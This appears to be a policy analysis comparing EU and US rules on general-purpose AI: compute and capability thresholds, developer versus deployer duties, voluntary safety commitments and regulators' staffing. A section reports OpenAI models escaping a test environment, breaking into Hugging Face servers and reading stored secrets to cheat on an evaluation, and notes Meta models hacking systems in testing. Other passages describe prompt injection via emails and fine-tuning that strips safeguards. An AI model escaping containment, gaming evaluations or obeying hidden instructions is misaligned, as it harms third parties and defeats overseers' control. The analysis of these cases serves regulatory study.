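Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a double trigger because a model's capability doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. All general-purpose models would take a fairly cheap capability test, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those that scored highly or raised concerns would then take tests for specific dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Models meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would also take these tests, whatever their score.

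Safety testing comes closest to measuring what legislators care about, but the tests aren't ready. One survey found 144 sets of safety evaluations. Many were narrow, and many used questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing quite mature but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

The first stage could also exempt a model that has poor general knowledge but unusual skill in one dangerous field, unless its developer meant it for a sensitive use. If the safety tests mainly measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a developer could get its model out of the systemic-risk class by training it to refuse more often. The Commission, however, doesn't accept safeguards as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk. Testers would need a version without safeguards, at least for open-weight models, because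 users can remove the safeguards from those.

### Regulating the developer

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the duties to companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, instead of basing them on any one model. Much of the danger depends on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models from theft and what it lets them do internally.

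A rule that placed the duties on the company would help where the AI Act is uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations during testing. Under such a rule, it would matter much less whether the company had released the model, and regulators would have less need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

Total spending is harder to reduce than the cost of one model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, but that excludes earlier research and experiments. Spending is also a better measure than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory with no products or revenue could train one of the strongest models and escape most of the duties in California's law.

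But a spending threshold could cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and has no general-purpose model, so the law would still need some test of what the company makes. Companies might divide their spending among affiliates, and a European regulator may struggle to check a Chinese developer's accounts. The threshold would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

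### One distilled model under each trigger

Suppose a start-up that spends $40 million a year trains a 14-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It then fine-tunes the model on 5 billion tokens of a leading model's answers, using another 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and publishes the parameters. Even if the start-up has to count the compute used to generate the answers, the total hardly changes.

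The model gets 74% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on the science questions, 85% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval, for a score of about 2.37. It has 300,000 monthly users in the EU and is good at finding software flaws.

| Trigger | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Not covered | About an eighth of 10^25 FLOP |
| California and New York | Not covered | About 1/80 of 10^26 FLOP |
| Capability score | Depends on the reference model | Above GPT-4o (0.99), below o1-preview (2.79) |
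| User count | Not covered | Far fewer than a million users |
| Double trigger | Probably covered | Passes the capability screen, then does badly on cyber tests |
| Developer's spending, with a threshold of $1 billion | Not covered | $40 million a year |
| US classified cyber test | Not covered | The framework leaves out open-weight models |
| Designation by the Commission | Possible | The Commission can weigh its abilities and use of tools |

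The triggers that might cover this model depend on somebody examining it. The European Commission could cite the model's use of tools as a reason to designate it. But the start-up doesn't have to notify the Commission, so officials or the scientific panel would have to find the model, probably after people had started downloading it.

The outcome would be even stranger if the start-up had fine-tuned another company's 14-billion-parameter model. Its fine-tuning would use about 1/3,000 of the original compute, far below the Commission's one-third criterion. The start-up wouldn't be the model's provider unless the Commission considered the change significant for another reason.

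Extending the EU's duties to every model of this size would be a poor solution, since most of them are harmless. The AI Office could itself run a short set of dangerous-capability tests on widely downloaded models, which would cost much less and identify more of the dangerous ones.

### Proposals to raise the threshold

In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold by that August, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*).

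Germany also wanted a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the two governments hoped to reduce the burden on domestic companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code of Practice, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

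The Joint Research Centre study recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers older models that probably don't pose systemic risk. It also suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year. Another option it gives is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. David Sacks estimates that the leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, so this method would also give about 10^26 today. The imagined 400-billion-parameter model would then fall outside the class, and the EU's threshold would match those of California and New York.

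Models need less compute each year to reach the same abilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The study recommends raising it anyway, mainly because regulators can examine only a limited number of models. That makes sense if the threshold is meant to identify the leading models, but more of the models behind them would then face the systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designated them.

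In February 2026, an internal Commission plan included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The plan gave low priority to criteria for designating models with systemic risk, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. Its consolidated text of the Act from July 2026 kept the original figure, and by early December there was no public sign of a delegated act to change it.

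The Commission's order of priorities seems wrong. A higher compute threshold would save it work on models that have fallen behind, but the Commission would then need clear criteria for designating the smaller models that the threshold misses.

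## Should duties fall on the model's developer or on those who use it?

A good test for finding the riskiest models would determine which developers have duties, but those duties help only where the developer can prevent the harm. The EU's argument that many products share one model applies to faults that pass from the model to all of them, but not to a mistake that one employer makes with its own job applicants, however many other customers the model has.

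### Harms that start in the model

If a model has learned how to make a dangerous pathogen, that knowledge carries over to every product built on the model. The developer chooses the training data, so it can leave the material out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some they first filtered out text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on the subject than the unfiltered ones, even after further training on up to 300 million tokens about it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

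A downstream company couldn't have done this, so the study is good evidence for rules that apply to the model's developer. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. The software company often decides whether to connect one.

The Act's rules for models require a developer to deal with dangerous knowledge only if its model is in the systemic-risk class. NIST's Generative AI Profile is voluntary, but it covers developers of any size, so it reaches many more of them. Its action MG-3.1-004 recommends reviewing training data for weapons information and removing it where appropriate.

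### Harms that start in use

Suppose an employer uses a tool built on a general-purpose model to shortlist applicants. The tool picks 120 of 400 men, or 30%, and 54 of 300 women, or 18%. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and US agencies have traditionally treated anything below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. The same model might rank people fairly under another employer's criteria, so its developer would probably not find this problem by testing the model alone. The employer has these figures, and the company that sells the tool can compare results across its customers.

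The AI Act puts most of the duties on these two companies. The tool is a high-risk system, so its provider must check the data for bias, test the tool and write instructions. The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and assign competent staff to oversee it. However, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in Yicai, notes that the EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for supervision, though the deadline was August 2025.

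Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty mainly applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers, so most private employers won't have to do the assessment. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for it until 15 January 2027.

Discrimination law already applies in both the EU and the US. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue a software company as an agent of the employers that used its tools. NIST also recommends measuring performance for different groups. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes rather than intent. Rejected applicants can still sue, though few would see the figures in this example.

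### Harms that need both companies

Suppose the model behind an AI assistant follows instructions hidden in emails 2% of the time. If an attacker sends 1,000 such emails, about 20 attacks will succeed. Those attacks may do little damage if the assistant only drafts replies for a person to check. If it can send customer files on its own, the attacker may get about 20 files. The developer can lower the 2% rate, and the software company can remove the assistant's permission to send files.

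Under the Code of Practice, the developer of a systemic-risk model should test it with the tools that attackers or users would connect to it. The AI Act requires comparable care from a company that builds software on the model only if its product is high-risk. NIST recommends that both companies run tests, but leaves them to agree on how to divide the work.

The EU's rules on AI-generated content show that a law can divide a task more clearly, by giving each company the part it controls. Since August 2026, providers of image-generating systems have had to build in a machine-readable mark, while an organisation that publishes a deepfake has to label it visibly. A shop that uses AI to read its customers' emotions must put up a notice.

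A contract can also change who is responsible. According to PPC Land, under the Commission's guidelines a developer remains responsible for its model when another company builds it into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. If that company sells the product in the EU anyway, it takes on the developer's duties and would have to document a model it didn't train, possibly without the developer's help.

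The EU has made it easier for injured people to sue without knowing which company was at fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the maker of the finished product even if the defect was in the model, and doesn't have to prove carelessness. This addresses part of the problem that Wang and colleagues described, but the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses.

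### What developers tell downstream companies

Article 53 entitles a software company to information about a model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, size, licence, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't mention test results. A company building a hiring tool could receive everything on the list and still not know how the model treats women's CVs, although it could argue that bias is one of the limitations it needs to understand.

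A hospital that only uses the finished assistant has no right to this information under Article 53. The hospital relies on what the software company passes on. The Act requires that company to supply detailed instructions only for high-risk systems, so the hospital's best protection is its contract with the company.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues scored developers on their openness. The average fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 a year earlier, partly because the questions were harder and new companies were included. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed especially little about training data and how people use their models after release, information that would help a software company predict what might go wrong.

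The index measures only public information, but a large bank may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. A small software company has much less bargaining power and probably must rely on what the developer publishes. The index also came out before the Commission could enforce Article 53. According to 高, downstream companies have been able to complain to the Commission about a developer's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity since August 2026. The number and outcome of these complaints would be better evidence than a public score, if the Commission publishes them.

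### A fine-tuned model with weaker safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. The model's rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. People who set out to remove the safeguards can weaken them further. O'Brien and colleagues note that safeguards added after the initial training have seldom withstood more than brief fine-tuning aimed at undoing them.

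Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on its past conversations with customers, and its chatbot becomes much more willing to answer dangerous questions. The model's developer may be exempt from giving the company documentation, because the model is open source and below the systemic-risk threshold. The company normally doesn't become a provider of the model, because its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original compute. A travel chatbot also isn't a high-risk system. The company has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but the Act doesn't require it to check whether the safeguards still work.

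The Commission could argue that the fine-tuning changed the model significantly, regardless of how much compute it used. That argument would be more plausible for a model that could cause serious harm than for one that repeats what a search engine would find. If the original model had been in the systemic-risk class, its developer would have had to consider modified versions before release, but it still couldn't repair the travel company's copy.

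NIST's guidance fits this case better. Action MG-3.1-003 recommends reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning. The travel company could do this in a basic way by sending the model 300 dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing how many it answers. If the number rises from 1 to 48, the company knows it has to restore the safeguards or add a filter. This test would cost little, so it would be reasonable to require it by law, but not to give the company all the duties of a model developer.

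Neither the advice nor such a duty would stop someone who removes the safeguards on purpose. Only the original developer can make this harder, before release, for instance by filtering the training data. Duties on the original developer are therefore more important for open-weight models than for models behind an API, where the developer can still cut off a customer. But the EU imposes those duties only on the most capable models, and the American pre-release framework excludes open-weight models.

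### ChatGPT under two EU laws

OpenAI both develops the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so no other company can take over its duties. The EU still regulates the two separately, with the AI Act covering what the model can do and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covering how the service affects users and society. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini thinks the DSA now lets the Commission address risks in the application itself.

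The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, submit to independent audits and give outside researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It will also have to keep a public record of its advertisements.

Suppose ChatGPT gives many voters the wrong date for an election. The model may have invented the date, the search function may have picked an unreliable website, or the interface may have made an old page look current. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to connect the error to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, which would be difficult. The DSA explicitly covers risks to elections, wherever in the product the error arose. OpenAI could meet its duty by changing the ranking of sources or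 showing an official notice.

The AI Act and the DSA overlap where a risk comes from both the model and the service. If a model is built into a service that the Commission has designated under the DSA, a recital in the AI Act presumes that the company has met the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI therefore shouldn't have to assess election risks twice. The presumption shouldn't apply to risks from weapons or loss of control, because these go well beyond the risks from online services that the DSA addresses.

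It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) treat ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. The Commission also calls it a hybrid service, but designated it only as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages.

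The AI Act and the DSA may both cover a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, although The Next Web argues that it is not a systemic risk under the AI Act and not clearly a search risk under the DSA. Dependence among many users could affect public health, which the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes, and the DSA's risk categories include harm to minors and to mental well-being. But dependence isn't one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess, so the AI Act would cover it only if OpenAI, or later the Commission, decided that the harm is systemic and comes from the model's advanced capabilities. The DSA seems better suited to it, since a company can reduce dependence by changing the product, for example by adding reminders to take a break.

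Other chatbots may escape the DSA even if they use the same model as ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* notes that a business doesn't inherit ChatGPT's status by using OpenAI's API. A homework assistant with 200,000 teenage users would therefore have lighter duties than ChatGPT, even if it caused more dependence per user. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) describes a similar problem with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The Commission can use the DSA against X for what Grok does there, but not necessarily against Grok itself.

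The United States has no federal counterpart to the DSA's duties. NIST lists emotional attachment among the risks of generative AI and recommends testing how people interact with a system. This advice would be useful to the maker of the homework assistant, but the main deterrents to ignoring it are lawsuits and state law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

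The case for duties on the developer is about as strong as it can be here, because no downstream company was involved and rules for users would not have helped. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could contain the models, watch the test and stop it. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications in May but let the training continue.

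The Act's exclusion for research and testing before release makes it unclear whether a developer's duties begin before then. Huxiu concludes that they begin only when the developer places a model on the market, and calls this a structural gap. The Commission's guidelines seem to support an earlier start. PPC Land quotes them as saying that a model's life cycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) advises that the duties apply throughout the life cycle.

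These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the guidelines don't clearly create duties for a model that never reaches the market. The answer may therefore differ between the two OpenAI models.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which went on general release on 9 July. Even if OpenAI was testing a version with fewer safeguards, the guidelines would normally count that version as the same model. Article 55 therefore very probably applied to the testing of Sol.

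Models used only inside the company that developed them are a harder case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She argues that companies can't assume the Act excludes such models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of Article 2 that would include models used internally, and tests them against the exceptions for research and development.

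Much depends on what the developer uses the model for. Recital 97, which discusses developers that build their own models into their own products, excludes purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If OpenAI's engineers used the research model to write code for ChatGPT, the Commission could argue that this use was essential to a product. If they used it only for experiments, OpenAI would have the better argument. The Act's exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions", but legislators wrote that phrase for planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

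The same uncertainty affects reporting. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the Act may not require reports of future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. But 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

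The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Copying another company's code may not qualify. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. Axios reports that Meta's models have also hacked real systems during testing, but Meta refused to sign the Code, so the Commission has a weaker basis for demanding that it promptly report such an incident.

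The Commission would have trouble defending a fine for what OpenAI did in July, because its enforcement powers began only after the break-in. It can still ask questions, as it has done, and use those powers against any failure that continued after they began.

Whether a model is released matters less under US federal policy because the policy imposes no duty. The high-security environment used for reviews under Executive Order 14409 might have prevented the escape, but only if OpenAI had submitted the models before testing them. Officials prefer nearly finished models, and a developer has little reason to submit one it never plans to release.

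NIST's guidance is more relevant, since it covers both plans for halting a dangerous system and incidents during training and evaluation. SB 53 requires OpenAI to send California summaries of internal risks. These might have warned officials, but the law wouldn't have let the state stop the test. Hugging Face could have sued but chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage, according to Huxiu.

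### Which harms each approach reaches

| Harm | Who can best prevent it | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge in a leading model | Developer | Binding duties to assess and reduce the risk | NIST guidance; voluntary federal tests; safety frameworks under state law |
| Bias in a hiring tool | Tool's provider and employer | Discrimination law; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Discrimination law; NIST guidance |
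| Hidden instructions in emails | Developer and software company | Duties on developers of leading models; on the software company only if its product is high-risk | NIST guidance |
| Safeguards weakened by fine-tuning | Company that fine-tunes, or the original developer if the change is deliberate | Usually no duty on the company that fine-tunes | NIST recommends a new assessment |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Company that runs the chatbot | Partly covered for ChatGPT; unclear for smaller services | NIST guidance; lawsuits; some state laws |
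| Break-in by a model used only internally | Developer | Disputed | NIST guidance; risk summaries to California |

The EU's duties deal best with dangerous abilities in the leading models that companies sell. American guidance covers more of the ordinary work of building and using AI products, and gives the travel company advice that the AI Act doesn't provide. Both approaches rely heavily on discrimination law to address biased decisions, at least until the EU's high-risk rules apply.

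Neither approach reliably prevents harm from a small open-weight model that someone has deliberately made dangerous. That person won't follow guidance, and the original developer usually has no duty to prepare for such harm. Both approaches do little about consumer chatbots that are too small for the DSA and too ordinary for the high-risk list. Rules for the model's developer wouldn't fix that, because the company that runs the chatbot makes most of the relevant choices.

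The gap for internal models is different, because the responsible company is known and has full control. EU legislators could close it by starting the duties on leading models at training or internal use, whether or not the developer plans a release. Illinois' safety legislation already lists development as a trigger, though Huxiu notes that its main disclosure duties depend on deployment.

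## Do developers manage risks without being obliged to, and can authorities check?

Much of the case for guidance depends on developers managing risks even when the law doesn't require it. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing what companies promised with what they published.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased models from theft.

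In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Protection against theft had the lowest average of any commitment, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies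 fit the lower figure.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, since thieves could use them. A high score can also make a company look better than it is. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it a passing score on protecting children, even though its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect.

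The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better than those of the later signatories.

### What companies write in their safety frameworks

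After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Some of the gap probably exists because the field is young, while airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to work out their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. The difference was largest in governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and most didn't mention an executive in charge of risk.

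All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many wrote in their frameworks that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A company can hardly break a promise worded like that. The wording matters now that laws refer to these frameworks. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

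Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence came from public sources up to 3 June 2026 and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

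| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter? | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
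| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers especially criticized developers for breaking or weakening their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous level, and some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable alternative.

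The Future of Life Institute is not neutral on AI regulation. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for such regulation, listed on its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, joined November's open letter calling for full enforcement of the EU's rules. The indicators include whether a company signed the EU's Code, how it lobbies on safety regulation and whether it answered the institute's own survey, so a company that manages risks carefully but opposes regulation could score lower.

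But these indicators all belong to one of the six areas, and they don't explain the low grades in the other five. The retreat from pause pledges is also easier to check than a grade, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. That retreat is the best evidence here for Amodei's argument that a company finds it hard to keep a burdensome promise when its rivals have made none.

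### Does anyone follow NIST's guidance?

The White House commitments and the safety frameworks concern a few large developers, while NIST wrote its guidance for any organisation that uses AI. Reliable figures on how many organisations follow that guidance are scarce. NIST doesn't register users of the AI RMF or the Generative AI Profile, and nobody has to report using them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks how organisations respond to problems such as bias and privacy, but a company can work on those without using either document.

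Even in a good survey, researchers would need to establish what respondents mean by "use". Two banks could truthfully answer that they use NIST's framework even if one carried out 150 of the Profile's 212 actions and the other copied the four headings of the AI RMF into a policy that its staff never read.

There is also no good evidence that following the guidance reduces harm. Suppose a survey found 4 serious errors per 10,000 conversations at banks that follow the Profile and 6 at banks that don't. The banks that follow it might make fewer errors only because they are larger and have better engineers. To tell whether the guidance made the difference, researchers would have to compare similar banks before and after some of them adopted it, and the banks would have to count errors in the same way. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both too recent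 for there to be much evidence of how well they work.

The guidance can still be useful, since checking a chatbot's citations will find some wrong ones, whoever recommends the check. But nobody has shown how many organisations do such checks because NIST recommended them.

### Did the EU's duties change what developers do?

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the EU's duties began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Nearly all the evidence on how developers behave comes from before the duties or from that first year, so it can't show what enforcement does.

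Many developers were already doing some of what the Code of Practice would require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what more than a dozen companies had committed to or done voluntarily. But when the Code appeared, several companies had no safety framework and many left safety tests out of the documents they published with a model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

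The frameworks later became fuller. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists versions from OpenAI in April 2025, Anthropic in May and Meta in July, all before the duties applied. It also lists versions from xAI in August and Google DeepMind in September. By June 2026 all five companies had published fuller versions. The institute's reviewers connected this with approaching deadlines in the EU and the United States.

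It is hard to tell whether developers manage risks voluntarily or because of legal duties. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code but still expanded its framework and added provisions on loss of control. California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, also covers loss of control, so it could explain the change without any influence from the EU. Reputation could explain it too, since Meta competes for staff and customers with companies that already had detailed frameworks.

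Google DeepMind's additions are better evidence of European influence because they include manipulation, which is one of the Code's four named risks but isn't among the catastrophic risks in California's law. Still, this is one addition by one company, and Google's own researchers may have wanted it anyway.

Model reports are harder to compare because, under the Code, the AI Office receives the full reports and the public gets summaries. A company could therefore have improved its risk assessments a great deal without outsiders seeing it. The European Commission describes its talks with developers in the first year as a way to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but gives no examples of a practice that changed. Developers also have to publish summaries of their training data, but a year after this duty began, many had published only sketchy ones or none.

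### Signatories and non-signatories

The five companies in the table that signed the Code's safety chapter average 1.59, and the four that didn't average 0.89. This gap may exist because careful companies were more willing to sign. Before the Code existed, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed later, averaged 76% on the White House commitments, compared with 67% for Meta and 53% for all 16 companies.

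Changes in grades over time are a fairer test of whether signing has an effect. Between December 2025 and July 2026, grades fell for two signatories (OpenAI and xAI) and two non-signatories (Z.ai and DeepSeek). Only Meta's grade improved. The comparison covers few companies and the later edition added two indicators, so these changes don't show that signing has no effect. But they give the Commission little reason to treat a signature as evidence of good conduct.

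Comparing European and foreign companies is no more encouraging for the EU, since Mistral, a French company that signed the whole Code, came last. But the Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so Mistral's grade reflects the company more than the law. Developers also usually sell the same model worldwide. If the Act made OpenAI test a model more thoroughly, American users would benefit too, and a comparison of the EU and US markets would find no difference.

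China offers some evidence that binding rules can matter. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that Chinese rules on labelling content and reporting incidents gave companies there stronger basic accountability on some indicators than Western companies had. They also found that companies' practices generally fell short of the EU's Code. A visible label is much easier to enforce than an adequate risk assessment, so the Chinese result may not carry over to the EU's hardest duties.

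There is a little evidence from after enforcement began, though not about the largest developers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, where many smaller developers publish models, and found 1,394 model descriptions in English that mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,128 (81%) mostly stated who was responsible for complying, without explaining how anyone complied. A few model owners argued that the Act didn't apply to them, partly because they had misunderstood it. The researchers caution that a developer can comply without naming the Act, for example by publishing a training-data summary.

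The EU's duties have probably made some developers document more, but there is little public evidence that they have made models safer. Voluntary promises have a worse record on pausing, the most expensive commitment. Whether companies under the same pressure would be more likely to comply with a legal duty depends largely on whether they expect the AI Office to notice violations.

### The people who do the checking

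The AI Office's safety unit supervises the models with systemic risk. Stan put its staff at 36 in July 2026, and a New York Times report summarised by Uuk put it at about 40 in September. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the unit has more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of over 140 in the whole Office. If 50 to 80 models are above the compute threshold by the end of 2026, as the forecast described earlier implies, the unit would have fewer staff than models to supervise.

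Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people in total. The Commission wants to add about 40 to the two units in 2027, if the budget allows, which would bring the total to about 111. Lawfare reports that the non-profit Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

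The new jobs may be hard to fill. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total, for specialists in areas such as biological weapons, model theft and AI chips. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a general EU selection test. Many of the best-qualified people already work for the companies they would supervise. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two earlier rounds and the safety unit did attract some top researchers.

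Contractors can fill part of the gap. The AI Office put out a tender worth €9.08 million for help assessing risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. But according to Lawfare, qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer than the Office's own staff. Developers that signed the Code need independent evaluators too, so they may compete with the AI Office for them.

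CAISI, its nearest American counterpart, is also short of money. Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House (2026) asking for full funding. A government loan brought its budget for the 2026 fiscal year to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year. If CAISI spent half of its $15 million on staff who cost $250,000 each, it could employ 30 people. CAISI works alongside the NSA, which has far greater resources and decides which models count as covered frontier models. How much the NSA spends on testing AI isn't public.

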